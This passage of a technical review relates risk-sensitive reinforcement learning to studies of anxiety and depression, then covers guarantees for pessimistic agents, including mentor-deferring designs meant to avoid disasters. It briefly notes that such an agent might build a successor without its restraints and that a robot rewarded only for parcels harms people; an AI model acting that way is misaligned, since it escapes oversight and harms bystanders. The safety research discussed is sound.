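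Changing the readout alone would help only the person with a low α. If α suddenly rose to 1, someone who had stored an accurate distribution for the party would accept the next invitation. Recovery would be slower if they had learned by the nested rule, because their stored values would still reflect the low α, or if they had avoided parties for so long that they no longer knew what parties were like.

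In the other three models, the readout does not cause the problem. Restoring the learning rates helps only once new outcomes arrive. For silenced neurons, recovery depends largely on whether the optimistic values in the striatum survive while the neurons that update them are inactive. If the values survive, choices could recover as soon as those values influence behaviour again, but if they fade, the person has to relearn them. Botvinick and colleagues' simulations leave out the whole channel, so they don't distinguish these possibilities.

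Zorowitz and colleagues point out that correcting a person's belief may not be enough either. Suppose therapy raises *w* from 0.7 to 1, but the person still relies on the stored value of −0.9 for the trip to the café. They stay at home, so nothing corrects the value. If someone persuades them to go and their learning rate is 0.1, the stored value rises to −0.51 after one trip, −0.16 after two and 0.16 after three, and from then on they go willingly. A person who recalculates the value each time would go on the first day. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that such stored values could partly explain why avoidance is so hard to extinguish and why anxiety so often returns after treatment.

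## Studies of anxious and depressed people

Researchers have tested patients on gambles with stated odds and on games in which people learn the odds by playing. A pessimistic readout should affect choices in both tasks, but biased learning can affect only the games. Anxious people tend to avoid risk somewhat more than others, and in at least one study they did so even when they knew the odds. The results for depression are less consistent, and they suggest a difference in learning more than a dislike of risk.

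### Anxiety and stated odds

Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, compared 25 unmedicated people with generalised anxiety disorder with 23 healthy people. On each of 296 trials, participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. On gain-only trials, they could take a sure gain or gamble on a larger gain or nothing. On mixed trials, they could take £0 or a gamble that might win or lose money.

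Risk aversion can make people refuse either gamble. *Loss aversion*, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, can affect only the mixed trials, because nobody could lose money on the others. Charpentier and colleagues estimated both from a model in which a gamble with a possible win *g* and a possible loss *l* is worth

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^{\rho} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\, l^{\rho}$$

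A ρ below 1 means risk aversion for gains, and a λ above 1 means loss aversion. The last two rows of the table follow from the average parameters:

| | Anxious group | Healthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Average ρ | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Average λ | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of £10 or nothing | £2.93 | £4.53 |
| Win needed to accept an even chance of losing £10 | £35 | £23 |

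The groups differed in risk aversion by 0.72 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen patient would be more risk-averse than a randomly chosen healthy person about 69 per cent of the time. The groups differed in loss aversion by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Unequal learning rates alone can't explain this result, because participants knew the odds. A pessimistic readout, such as CVaR or a low expectile, could explain it by giving the better of two equally likely outcomes less than half the weight. To match the table's values for the gain-only gamble, that weight would have to be 0.45 in the healthy group and 0.29 in the anxious group. With those weights, the anxious group should demand twice as large a win as the healthy group before risking £10, but the fitted parameters imply a win only about 50% larger. Curved utility therefore describes the averages a little better, though 25 patients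 are probably too few to decide between the two explanations.

The experiment had other limits. Thirteen of the patients were also depressed, and every choice came in the middle of a memory task with pictures of faces or objects.

Later studies differ on loss aversion. Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025), in *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, used an online gambling task that also separated risk aversion from loss aversion. The 54 people with many symptoms of generalised anxiety were more loss-averse than the 61 less anxious people. In *Disentangling components of suboptimal risky decision making*, a study of 526 adults, anxious and depressive distress altered choices only when losses were possible, and more distressed people then picked the mathematically better option less reliably. When only gains were possible, participants tended to seek risk whatever their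 level of distress.

The broader link between anxiety and caution has more support. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute combined 68 samples with 9,544 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear or anxiety and either lower risk taking or higher estimates of risk, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between people. The results varied widely, and the samples included both patients and healthy people whom experimenters had frightened.

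### Depression and stated odds

In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, Chung, Kadlec and colleagues (2017) gave 65 people with depression and 33 without it nine choices between two gambles. One gamble paid $5.00 or $4.00, and the other paid $9.63 or $0.25. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both gambles and rose from 10 to 90 per cent over the nine choices. Participants saw no outcomes until the end, when the researchers played out one of their choices for money.

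The depressed and comparison groups were risk-averse to a similar degree. Among those who completed all four visits, the average exponent of the utility function was 0.46 in the depressed group and 0.50 in the comparison group (p = 0.43). Within the depressed group, risk preference was unrelated to the severity of depressive or anxious symptoms.

This is the expected result if depression affects learning but not the readout. The study also provides evidence against the idea that every reward is worth less to depressed people. If rewards were worth 60 per cent as much to them, differences between options would influence their choices 60 per cent as strongly. The parameter that measures this influence was about 95 per cent as large in depressed people (3.25) as in the others (3.41).

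The nine choices give only a coarse measure, however. People with exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 would make the same choices, because both would switch to the riskier gamble when the chance of the higher payoff reached 70 per cent. The result also conflicts with a meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that the meta-analysis found depressed people were 0.31 standard deviations worse at valuing options, with a similar deficit in reinforcement learning and a larger one in developing a bias towards the more rewarded response.

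### Prediction errors and mood

In *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) scanned 32 people with depression and 20 without it, using lotteries that required no learning. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both groups, and the signal was, if anything, slightly stronger in the depressed group. This result doesn't support the idea that depressed people avoid gambles because wins produce weaker prediction errors in their brains.

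In a separate gambling task, 54 depressed people and 20 controls rated their happiness every two or three trials. Better-than-expected outcomes raised happiness about equally in both groups. Among 1,833 people who played a version on their phones, the effect of prediction errors on mood increased only very slightly with the severity of depression (a correlation of 0.05). People with more severe depression had a lower baseline mood, the part of their happiness that recent events in the game did not explain (a correlation of −0.30 in the phone sample).

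These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that depression silences optimistic dopamine neurons. In the earlier five-channel example, losing the top two channels weakened the response to wins even after learning had finished. If dopamine channels respond to described gambles in the same way, the scans should have shown a weaker signal. Bennett and Niv's learning rule fits the scans better, because normal prediction errors could still have unequal effects on the synapses they change. Rutledge and colleagues likewise suggest that depression leaves the dopamine signal intact but changes its effects on its targets.

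Studies of learning have found weaker prediction error signals in depressed people. In *Impaired reward prediction error encoding and striatal-midbrain connectivity in depression*, Kumar, Goer and colleagues (2018) compared 25 unmedicated depressed people with 26 controls during reward and punishment learning, and reported an impaired reward signal in the depressed group. In *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression*, prediction error signals in the ventral tegmental area and left nucleus accumbens were about 0.7 standard deviations weaker in people with unipolar depression than in controls. The use of learning tasks may explain why these results conflict with those of Rutledge and colleagues. Differences in severity may also contribute, because the patients Rutledge and colleagues scanned had at least moderate depression but were recruited from primary care, which excluded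 more severe forms.

Anxiety may affect mood differently. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that mood responded more strongly to prediction errors in more anxious people, but only when they pooled their data from 1,026 people.

### Learning from wins and losses

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, including 1,242 patients. They first averaged the published parameters in the usual way. In the only 14 studies that fitted separate learning rates for rewards and punishments, patients' reward learning rates were 0.15 standard deviations lower than controls' (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference −0.31 to 0.01), and their punishment learning rates were 0.04 lower (−0.31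 to 0.23). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Pike and Robinson then developed a method that could use all 27 studies:

1. They took the learning model that each study had fitted to its participants.
2. They used these models to simulate how the same people would behave in five standard tasks.
3. They fitted a common set of models to all the simulated choices and compared the resulting parameters.

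By this method, patients' punishment learning rates were 0.107 standard deviations higher than those of controls, and their reward learning rates were 0.021 lower. Both differences would lower τ, which fits Bennett and Niv's theory. But a difference of 0.107 is very small, since a randomly chosen patient would have a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control only 53 per cent of the time.

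The published confidence interval for this difference, 0.107 to 0.108, makes the result look more certain than it is, because its narrowness reflects the enormous number of simulated choices rather than the number of patients. The method also assumes that a model fitted to one task can predict behaviour in another, and Pike and Robinson acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. However, their checks suggested that the method usually underestimates true differences.

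The two analyses also differ on which learning rate changes. The simulations point mainly to faster learning from punishment, while Botvinick and colleagues emphasise weaker learning from good outcomes. Since the patients had a mixture of anxiety and depression, the average across them may not describe either condition well.

Other studies of learning have given conflicting results:

- Gillan and colleagues found no relation between depression and simple learning in about 1,400 people online, according to *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making*.
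- *Metabolism and the Mind* found that people with *higher* reward learning rates had slightly worse depression (a correlation of 0.18), the opposite of what Bennett and Niv's theory predicts. This was an exploratory analysis.
- Pulcu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity*, tested 40 people with current depression, 39 who had recovered and 40 healthy volunteers. They varied the size of wins and losses, and attributed the difference in depression to a weaker response to outcomes.
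- *Investigating Learning, Decision-Making, and Mental Health in Pregnancy* found mostly negligible associations between symptoms and learning parameters, including in a sample of 190 people.

Some of the conflict between findings may come from the models used. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* attributes slower improvement in patients to the strategies they prefer, and warns that fitting a standard learning model can make a difference in strategy look like a difference in learning rate.

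Most of these studies did not test a pessimistic readout. *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits* (Lin and Dolan, 2024) tested one with a model that learns a distribution by Bayes' rule and then applies CVaR. The model's α predicted participants' preference for wide or narrow distributions with the same mean better than a range of alternative parameters. However, because the model assumes unbiased learning, any pessimism in participants' choices is counted as pessimism in the readout, even if it came from learning.

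Evidence on exploration is also mixed. Someone who applies a low α to model uncertainty should avoid unfamiliar options. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* found three studies in which more anxious people explored less and three in which they explored more. In the three studies that found more exploration, people chose repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs, and some of the evidence suggested that anxious people were exploring deliberately to reduce uncertainty.

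### Worry and planning

Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, studied worry in a task with two goals. As *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes the task, healthy participants learned how likely each of two actions was to produce a reward token and a punishment token. Before each choice, they found out which token would count. On reward trials, the punishment token had no effect, but participants still tended to avoid it, and those who worried more avoided it more strongly.

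A low α can't explain this behaviour. Suppose one action produces the reward token 70 per cent of the time and the punishment token 60 per cent, while the other produces them 50 and 20 per cent of the time. On a reward trial, the punishment token has no effect, so the first action is at least as good at every α. A person who chooses the second action accepts a lower chance of reward to avoid a harmless token.

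Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* interprets such behaviour as poor control over when to plan, so that people who worry start planning to avoid threats when doing so only harms them. In Gagne and Dayan's theory, by contrast, worry is the best use of spare time for someone who cares mostly about bad outcomes. Experimenters could test the two theories against each other by making a threat irrelevant. A person with a low α should then stop planning for it, while someone with poor control over planning should continue.

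Anxiety may also spread from one task to another. *Anxiety biases task generalization* examined how anxiety affects the way people apply what they have learned to new situations. Participants learned to steer several types of vehicle online, and one type became associated with the threat of being judged by others. If a person plans using the wrong vehicle's rules, the bias arises before any learning rate or readout has an effect.

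The evidence that anxiety affects planning is still modest. *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection* found that more anxious people planned less when seeking protection than when seeking reward, but the effect was very small (R² = 0.02).

### Fewer losses or lower earnings

In Charpentier and colleagues' experiment, the anxious group gambled less than the healthy group on gain-only trials (d = 0.79), where the worst outcome was winning nothing, and about equally often on mixed trials (d = 0.11). These rates are only a rough guide, because the researchers adjusted the amounts to each person. If the choice were between a sure £4 and an even chance of £10 or nothing, a person with the anxious group's average ρ would take the £4, giving up £1 on average even though they could not lose money by gambling.

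Caution can prevent some harm when a task includes punishments. In Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, people whom the task made more anxious chose the safe option more often and collected fewer rewards. The number of rewards doesn't show whether they were too cautious, because that depends on how unpleasant they found the punishment.

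In *Behavior in motivational conflicts is determined by magnitude of potential outcomes*, people who responded more to possible losses and less to possible gains collected fewer coins. More anxious people did not consistently show this pattern. In the online sample, they responded more strongly to possible gains, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Rutledge and colleagues found no significant difference between depressed and healthy people in risk taking or earnings.

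These laboratory results suggest that anxious people often give up more reward through caution than avoiding the harm is worth, but the possible harms in the experiments were minor. Ferrari and colleagues also asked participants about face masks and COVID vaccination, which are precautions against a serious harm. To find out whether cautious people were safer, researchers would also have to record infections and what people gave up to avoid them.

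### Danger, pessimism and cause

A person can be cautious because they weight bad outcomes heavily or because they correctly believe that bad outcomes are common. Suppose two people might be insulted at a party. One thinks the chance is 10 per cent and has α = 0.5, which doubles the weight of the worst outcome. The other is risk-neutral but has learned from experience that people insult them at 20 per cent of parties. They would make the same decision about whether to go, although only the first has an unusual attitude to risk.

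*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* likewise could not distinguish pessimistic beliefs from a low α in the mice that encountered a strange object. A short experiment may end before participants have enough evidence to correct a mistaken belief.

Stating the odds helps only if participants believe them. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the probability of the bad outcome, even in a 50–50 gamble. An experiment by Aylward and colleagues, described in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, offers better evidence for biased beliefs. Participants learned to press one key after one tone to win £4 and another key after a different tone to win £1. Pressing the wrong key won nothing. When they heard a tone in between, people with mood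 or anxiety symptoms chose the £1 key more often than others did. If the two tones seemed equally likely, the £4 key would be at least as good at every α, so a low α alone would not make anyone prefer the £1 key. The participants with symptoms may instead have thought the tone was more likely to be the £1 tone.

Comparisons between patients and healthy people also can't show what causes what. Risk aversion might lead to anxiety, anxiety might lead to risk aversion, or a dangerous environment might cause both. Researchers can test this by changing a person's state. In an experiment that induced worry, patients with symptoms of generalised anxiety were no more risk-averse than others beforehand, but became more risk-averse afterwards. This suggests that worry can cause risk aversion, at least briefly. Researchers can also study people during treatment. Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement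 Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, measured learning in people with depression before and after cognitive behavioural therapy. This design can show whether learning and symptoms change together, but not which changes first.

### How stable the parameters are

A parameter from a short task is useful for describing a patient only if the same person gets a similar value when retested. A *retest reliability* of 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. Chung and colleagues found that risk preference correlated at about 0.55 between visits in both depressed and healthy people.

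The reliability of learning rate estimates varies more from study to study. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, and found good reliability for both reward and punishment learning rates. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, which used repeated tests on a phone app, found reliabilities of 0.53 for learning from losses and 0.23 for learning from wins. Yamamori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between punishment learning rates in the first and second sessions, so people with a high rate in one tended to have a low rate in the other. τ is estimated from both learning rates, so an error in either makes the estimate less reliable.

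Practice can also change test results. In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) tested 101 people under threat of electric shock and found a stronger automatic bias towards avoidance in those with mood and anxiety disorders. But in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, participants repeated a similar task, and such biases shrank within three days while sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled. A change after treatment could therefore come from practice, and comparison with an untreated group that takes the same tests would help separate the two effects.

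Unreliable measures also make real associations harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between α and anxiety is 0.3, and the anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9. The expected correlation in the data is only 0.20 if the estimate of α has a reliability of 0.5, and 0.14 if it has a reliability of 0.23. A study would need about 85 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but about 400 for one of 0.14. Many of the patient studies had fewer than 100 participants, so their null results can't rule out modest differences in learning or readout.

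## What pessimistic value estimates can guarantee

A pessimistic agent may give extra weight to the bad outcomes in a distribution it has learned, or it may lower its estimate for any option it has little data on. Lowering the estimate is a response to model uncertainty, so the reduction shrinks as data come in, but the extra weight on bad outcomes stays. Researchers have proved guarantees for both kinds of pessimism, but most concern the return, and an agent with a good return can still do harm.

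### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

As mentioned earlier, CVaR at level α is the lowest mean that an imaginary opponent can produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by up to 1/α. To see why, let outcome $x_i$ have probability $p_i$ and multiplier $\xi_i$. The opponent solves

$$\min_{\xi}\ \sum_i p_i\,\xi_i\,x_i \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le \xi_i \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i p_i\,\xi_i = 1$$

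The new probabilities must add up to 1, so any weight added to one outcome has to come from others. The opponent therefore gives the largest multiplier to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and continues until the new probabilities add up to 1. If the largest multiplier is 1/α, the worst outcomes, whose original probabilities added up to α, now have all the probability. The opponent's mean is therefore the average of the worst fraction α of the original distribution, which is CVaR.

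If the true probability of every outcome is at most 1/α times the learned one, the opponent could have chosen the true distribution, so the true mean can't be lower than the learned CVaR. The delivery robot described earlier had learned a crash rate of 4 per cent, and at α = 0.05 it valued a delivery at −79.8, which is the mean reward when 80 per cent of deliveries end in a crash. The true mean can be lower only if the true crash rate is more than 20 times the learned one.

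Chow and colleagues prove a similar result for precommitted CVaR over many steps. The opponent can change the probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any complete path cannot exceed 1/α. At α = 0.1, it could make one bad event ten times as likely, or each of two successive events about 3.2 times as likely. With nested CVaR, the opponent can multiply probabilities by up to ten again at every step. Nested CVaR can still be the milder measure, as in the earlier survival example, because precommitted CVaR lets the opponent multiply a later risk by more than ten on paths it has already made less likely.

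These results assume a fixed limit on the model's error, but in practice the possible error may depend on what the agent does. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) proposes a variant called NCVaR for that case.

### Disasters missing from the data

CVaR gives no protection against an outcome to which the learned distribution assigns no probability, because any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose an ordinary trip earns 1, and a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs 10,000. The chance that 500 independent trips include no disaster is

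$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

About 61 per cent of the time, the robot's records consist of 500 rewards of 1. The CVaR estimated from these records is 1 at every α, although the true mean is about −9. The robot would need about 3,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

A robot can allow for a disaster it has never seen only if its model gives the disaster some probability from the start. For instance, it could begin by treating every disaster rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 500 trips without a disaster, it would estimate a 1 in 502 chance of one on the next trip, and at α = 0.05 it would act as if the chance were about 4 per cent. After 50,000 trips without a disaster, it would act as if the chance were about 0.04 per cent.

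*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proves that CVaR in this kind of model is a worst case over both the agent's beliefs about which world it is in and the events within that world. A single α can therefore guard against both bad luck and a mistaken belief, and the caution due to uncertain beliefs fades with experience. But α can guard against a disaster only if someone has included it in the model.

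### Lower confidence bounds

A more direct way to handle scarce data is to subtract a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin where there are fewer data. The result is a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the true value very likely exceeds.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show why an agent that learns from a fixed set of records needs such a margin. Suppose the records cover 11 options. The best option has a true mean reward of 1 and appears 100 times, while the other ten have a true mean of 0 and appear once each. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the option with the highest average will choose one of the ten worse options about 82 per cent of the time, because the highest of ten single draws usually exceeds 1.

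Suppose the agent subtracts 3/√N from each option's average, where N is the number of records for that option. This lowers the best option's average by 0.3 and each of the others by 3, so the agent picks a worthless option only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

The guarantee for a single choice takes one line to prove. Let Q(a) be the true value of option *a*, Q̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) its margin, and suppose every true value lies within its margin of the estimate. If â is the agent's choice and a* is the best option, then

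$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; Q(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's margin, however poor the data on the other options. In the example, this limit is 0.6, but it would be 6 if the best option had appeared only once. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the advantage as needing good coverage of one policy instead of all policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimism has a drawback, because the agent avoids actions with little data even when their true value is high.

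For tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the end and subtract a margin at each step *h*:

$$Q^-_h(s,a) = \bar r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V^-_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated average of the next state's pessimistic value. With high probability, the resulting policy's average return falls short of the best possible by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The margins must hold for all states and actions at once, and the data must come from the same world the agent will act in. The theorem remains true if the data cover the best policy poorly, but the limit on the shortfall may then be too large to be useful. If coverage is good and the world has a simple linear structure, quadrupling the number of recorded runs roughly halves the limit. Jin and colleagues also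 prove that no method can do much better in the linear case.

None of this makes the agent averse to outcome risk. As the data grow, the margins shrink towards zero and the agent maximises its average return. It would come to assign a value of 4 to the lever that pays 2 or 6.

### Ensembles and conservative critics

An agent whose neural network takes camera images as input almost never encounters the same state twice, so it can't set its margins by counting visits. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, which is several critics trained from different random starting points. Where the critics disagree, there is probably little data, and the agent can use their average estimate minus a multiple of their spread, or the lowest estimate.

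*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes taking the minimum over an ensemble as a standard way to prevent overestimated values. An agent that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Taking the minimum of two critics counteracts this, and was meant to improve accuracy rather than safety. If two independent estimates are each correct on average, the lower one is too low by an average of about 0.56 standard deviations, and the lowest of ten by about 1.54.

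However, critics trained on the same data are not independent. If 500 trips include no disaster, every critic can converge to a value of 1, so the minimum is also 1. Even for ordinary returns, Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum tended to overestimate value in their tests.

Their own method doesn't estimate uncertainty. While the critic learns, an added penalty lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises the values of actions that are common in the data. In a one-step task, the learned value of action *a* is

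$$\hat Q(a) = \bar r(a) - c\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Here r̄(a) is the average recorded reward, π(a) is how often the new policy takes the action, β(a) is how often the action appears in the data, and *c* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one action makes up 10 per cent of the data and another makes up 90 per cent, and the new policy takes each half the time. The penalty lowers the value of the rare action by 4c and raises that of the common one by 0.44c, so the policy's overall value falls by about 1.8c.

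Kumar and colleagues prove that if *c* is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. The proof also assumes that the data contain every action in each recorded state, which is hard to meet for a robot whose records may contain no example of the dangerous action.

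Pessimistic value estimates can also guarantee what is called safe policy improvement. With high probability, the new policy's return is at most a certain amount below that of the policy that collected the data. "Safe" refers only to the return. If the data come from drivers who speed, a policy that speeds just as much can satisfy the guarantee.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. The agent holds a large collection of possible world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It can also ask a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

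1. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value, meaning the lowest expected return in any of those models.
3. It samples one world model and one guess at the mentor's policy from its beliefs. If the mentor's value in that sample beats its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

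The proof of safety relies on an imaginary copy of the true world. The copy is identical until some event E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true world, so the copy never becomes less probable relative to it. If β is high enough to keep the copy among the models considered, any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then choose another action or call the mentor. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

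$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent originally gave to the copy. If that was one in a million, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a period of mentor control at the start could in effect raise $w_E$.

The theorem assumes that the collection includes the true world and the copy for E. Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by including every model that a computer could run within set limits of time and memory. They also assume that true rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the agent's guesses about the mentor include the mentor's real policy. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run value is at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, when the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of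 1 and a reward of ½, the agent learns to take the 1 more than half the time.

This approach has severe drawbacks. The calculation is infeasible except for very simple collections of models, and the proof sets no upper limit on learning time. The agent is as cautious about new beneficial events as about disasters. The protection also covers only the first occurrence of E, because if rewards continue afterward, the agent can rule out the copy.

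*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee with a simpler agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a reward of −L. Once the agent expects high rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it only a little but lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If the agent gives probability *q* to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)*q*. At L = 999, a *q* of 0.2 per cent is enough to bring in the mentor.

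If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, and the limit on how often mentors must step in for safety grows in proportion to L. Mentors also take over at random moments to show the agent what they know. The share of time this takes slowly approaches zero. With the theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and 4 per cent around the trillionth.

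Unlike the 2020 result, the new one bounds how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. The exact agent is still impossible to compute, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraints.

### How pessimism can fail to prevent harm

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses nothing for bumping into people. In a crowded corridor, it always delivers 8 parcels a day but bumps into several people. On an empty route with an unreliable lift, it bumps into nobody and delivers either 6 or 12 parcels a day, with equal probability. A risk-neutral robot takes the empty route, which averages 9 parcels. At α = 0.5, a pessimistic robot values the empty route at only 6, so it chooses the crowded corridor. Its pessimism leads it to bump into people because the reward counts only parcels.

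Pessimism about novelty offers some protection against this problem. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that an unfamiliar situation may be dangerous, and that the reward in it may no longer match what the designers wanted. Their agent would not bump into someone before a mentor had done so. But if a mentor did bump into someone and the rewards continued, the agent would have less and less reason to avoid doing the same.

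Doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose a robot carries urgent medicine. If it waits, the patient is certain to suffer 4 units of harm. If it goes, there is a 5 per cent chance of a crash that causes 50 units of harm, and otherwise nobody is harmed. Going causes less harm on average, 2.5 units against 4. At α = 0.1, however, going has a CVaR of −25 and waiting has a CVaR of −4, so a robot that maximises CVaR waits, accepting a certain smaller harm to avoid a rare severe one.

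*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. It presents an algorithm that learns only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. The option to abstain helps if abstaining is harmless, as it may be when an unsure car stops in a car park, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be dangerous.

Planning for the worst possible return can also do more harm than good, as it did in experiments by Gaskett that Cohen and Hutter cite. Gaskett's milder alternative assumes that the agent will sometimes take the worst action later, much like Zorowitz and colleagues' model of anxiety.

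Pessimism can keep an agent on a dangerous path because it knows that path well. Suppose a robot has learned that collisions occur on 2 per cent of trips through its usual corridor. A new corridor has had no collisions in 20 trips, so with 95 per cent confidence its collision rate is below about 14 per cent. A robot that judges each corridor by its upper limit stays in the old one. About 150 trips without a collision would bring the new corridor's limit below 2 per cent, but the robot never makes them. If the new corridor is free of collisions, the robot has 20 avoidable collisions in every 1,000 trips.

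This trap makes bees and people avoid a gamble after bad luck. It doesn't arise when an agent learns from fixed records, because the agent couldn't have collected more data anyway. An agent that keeps learning may never escape it, but forcing the agent to explore is also dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in any environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

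An agent can explore more safely if nearby places are similarly safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives each place a safety score that must stay above a threshold. The agent starts in an area known to be safe and enters a new place only if

$$\text{lower bound at a known safe place} - L \times \text{distance} \ge \text{threshold}$$

L is the fastest that the score can change with distance. With a threshold of 0, a lower bound of 0.6 and an L of 0.2 per metre, the robot may go up to 3 metres further. If more measurements raise the lower bound to 0.8, it may go up to 4 metres. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every place the agent visits is safe, provided that the confidence bounds all hold with that probability. The theorem doesn't apply if the score changes faster than L at a sudden drop, such as an unmarked staircase.

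### When harm has to fall

A pessimistic critic can guarantee a reduction in harm if the reward records the harm and the critic's estimate really is a lower bound. Suppose a policy earns an average of T from its task and causes an average of H harmful events, each of which costs *c*. Its value is T − cH. If the critic shows that this value is at least B, and the task can never pay more than T_max, then

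$$H \le \frac{T_{\max}-B}{c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \ge B$$

The delivery robots from the beginning each had 100 parcels to deliver. Suppose each delivery adds 1 to a robot's value and each collision subtracts 10. The ordinary robot, with 90 deliveries and 10 collisions, has a value of −10. The careful robot, with 98 deliveries and 2 collisions, has a value of 78. If a pessimistic critic's estimate of the careful robot's value is 60 or more, that robot causes at most 4 collisions on average and delivers at least 60 parcels, so it must be safer than the ordinary robot without just staying in its dock. If each collision subtracted only 1, the same estimate would allow up to 40 collisions.

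The estimate is a true lower bound only if the data come from the environment where the robot will work and the model gives some probability to disasters that haven't happened yet. The bound also has to hold for every policy the robot could have chosen, because the robot chooses after seeing the estimates. Finally, the robot must follow the policy that the critic evaluated, which an agent using fixed CVaR may fail to do. CVaR can serve as B, since it is never higher than the mean, as long as the learned probabilities are wrong by no more than the factor 1/α.

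When no policy has a high enough lower bound, the agent needs a fallback already known to be harmless, such as deferring to a mentor or stopping somewhere safe. Without one, it can still rank its options by their pessimistic values, but even the highest-ranked one may cause serious harm.

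## Risk-averse agents in simulation

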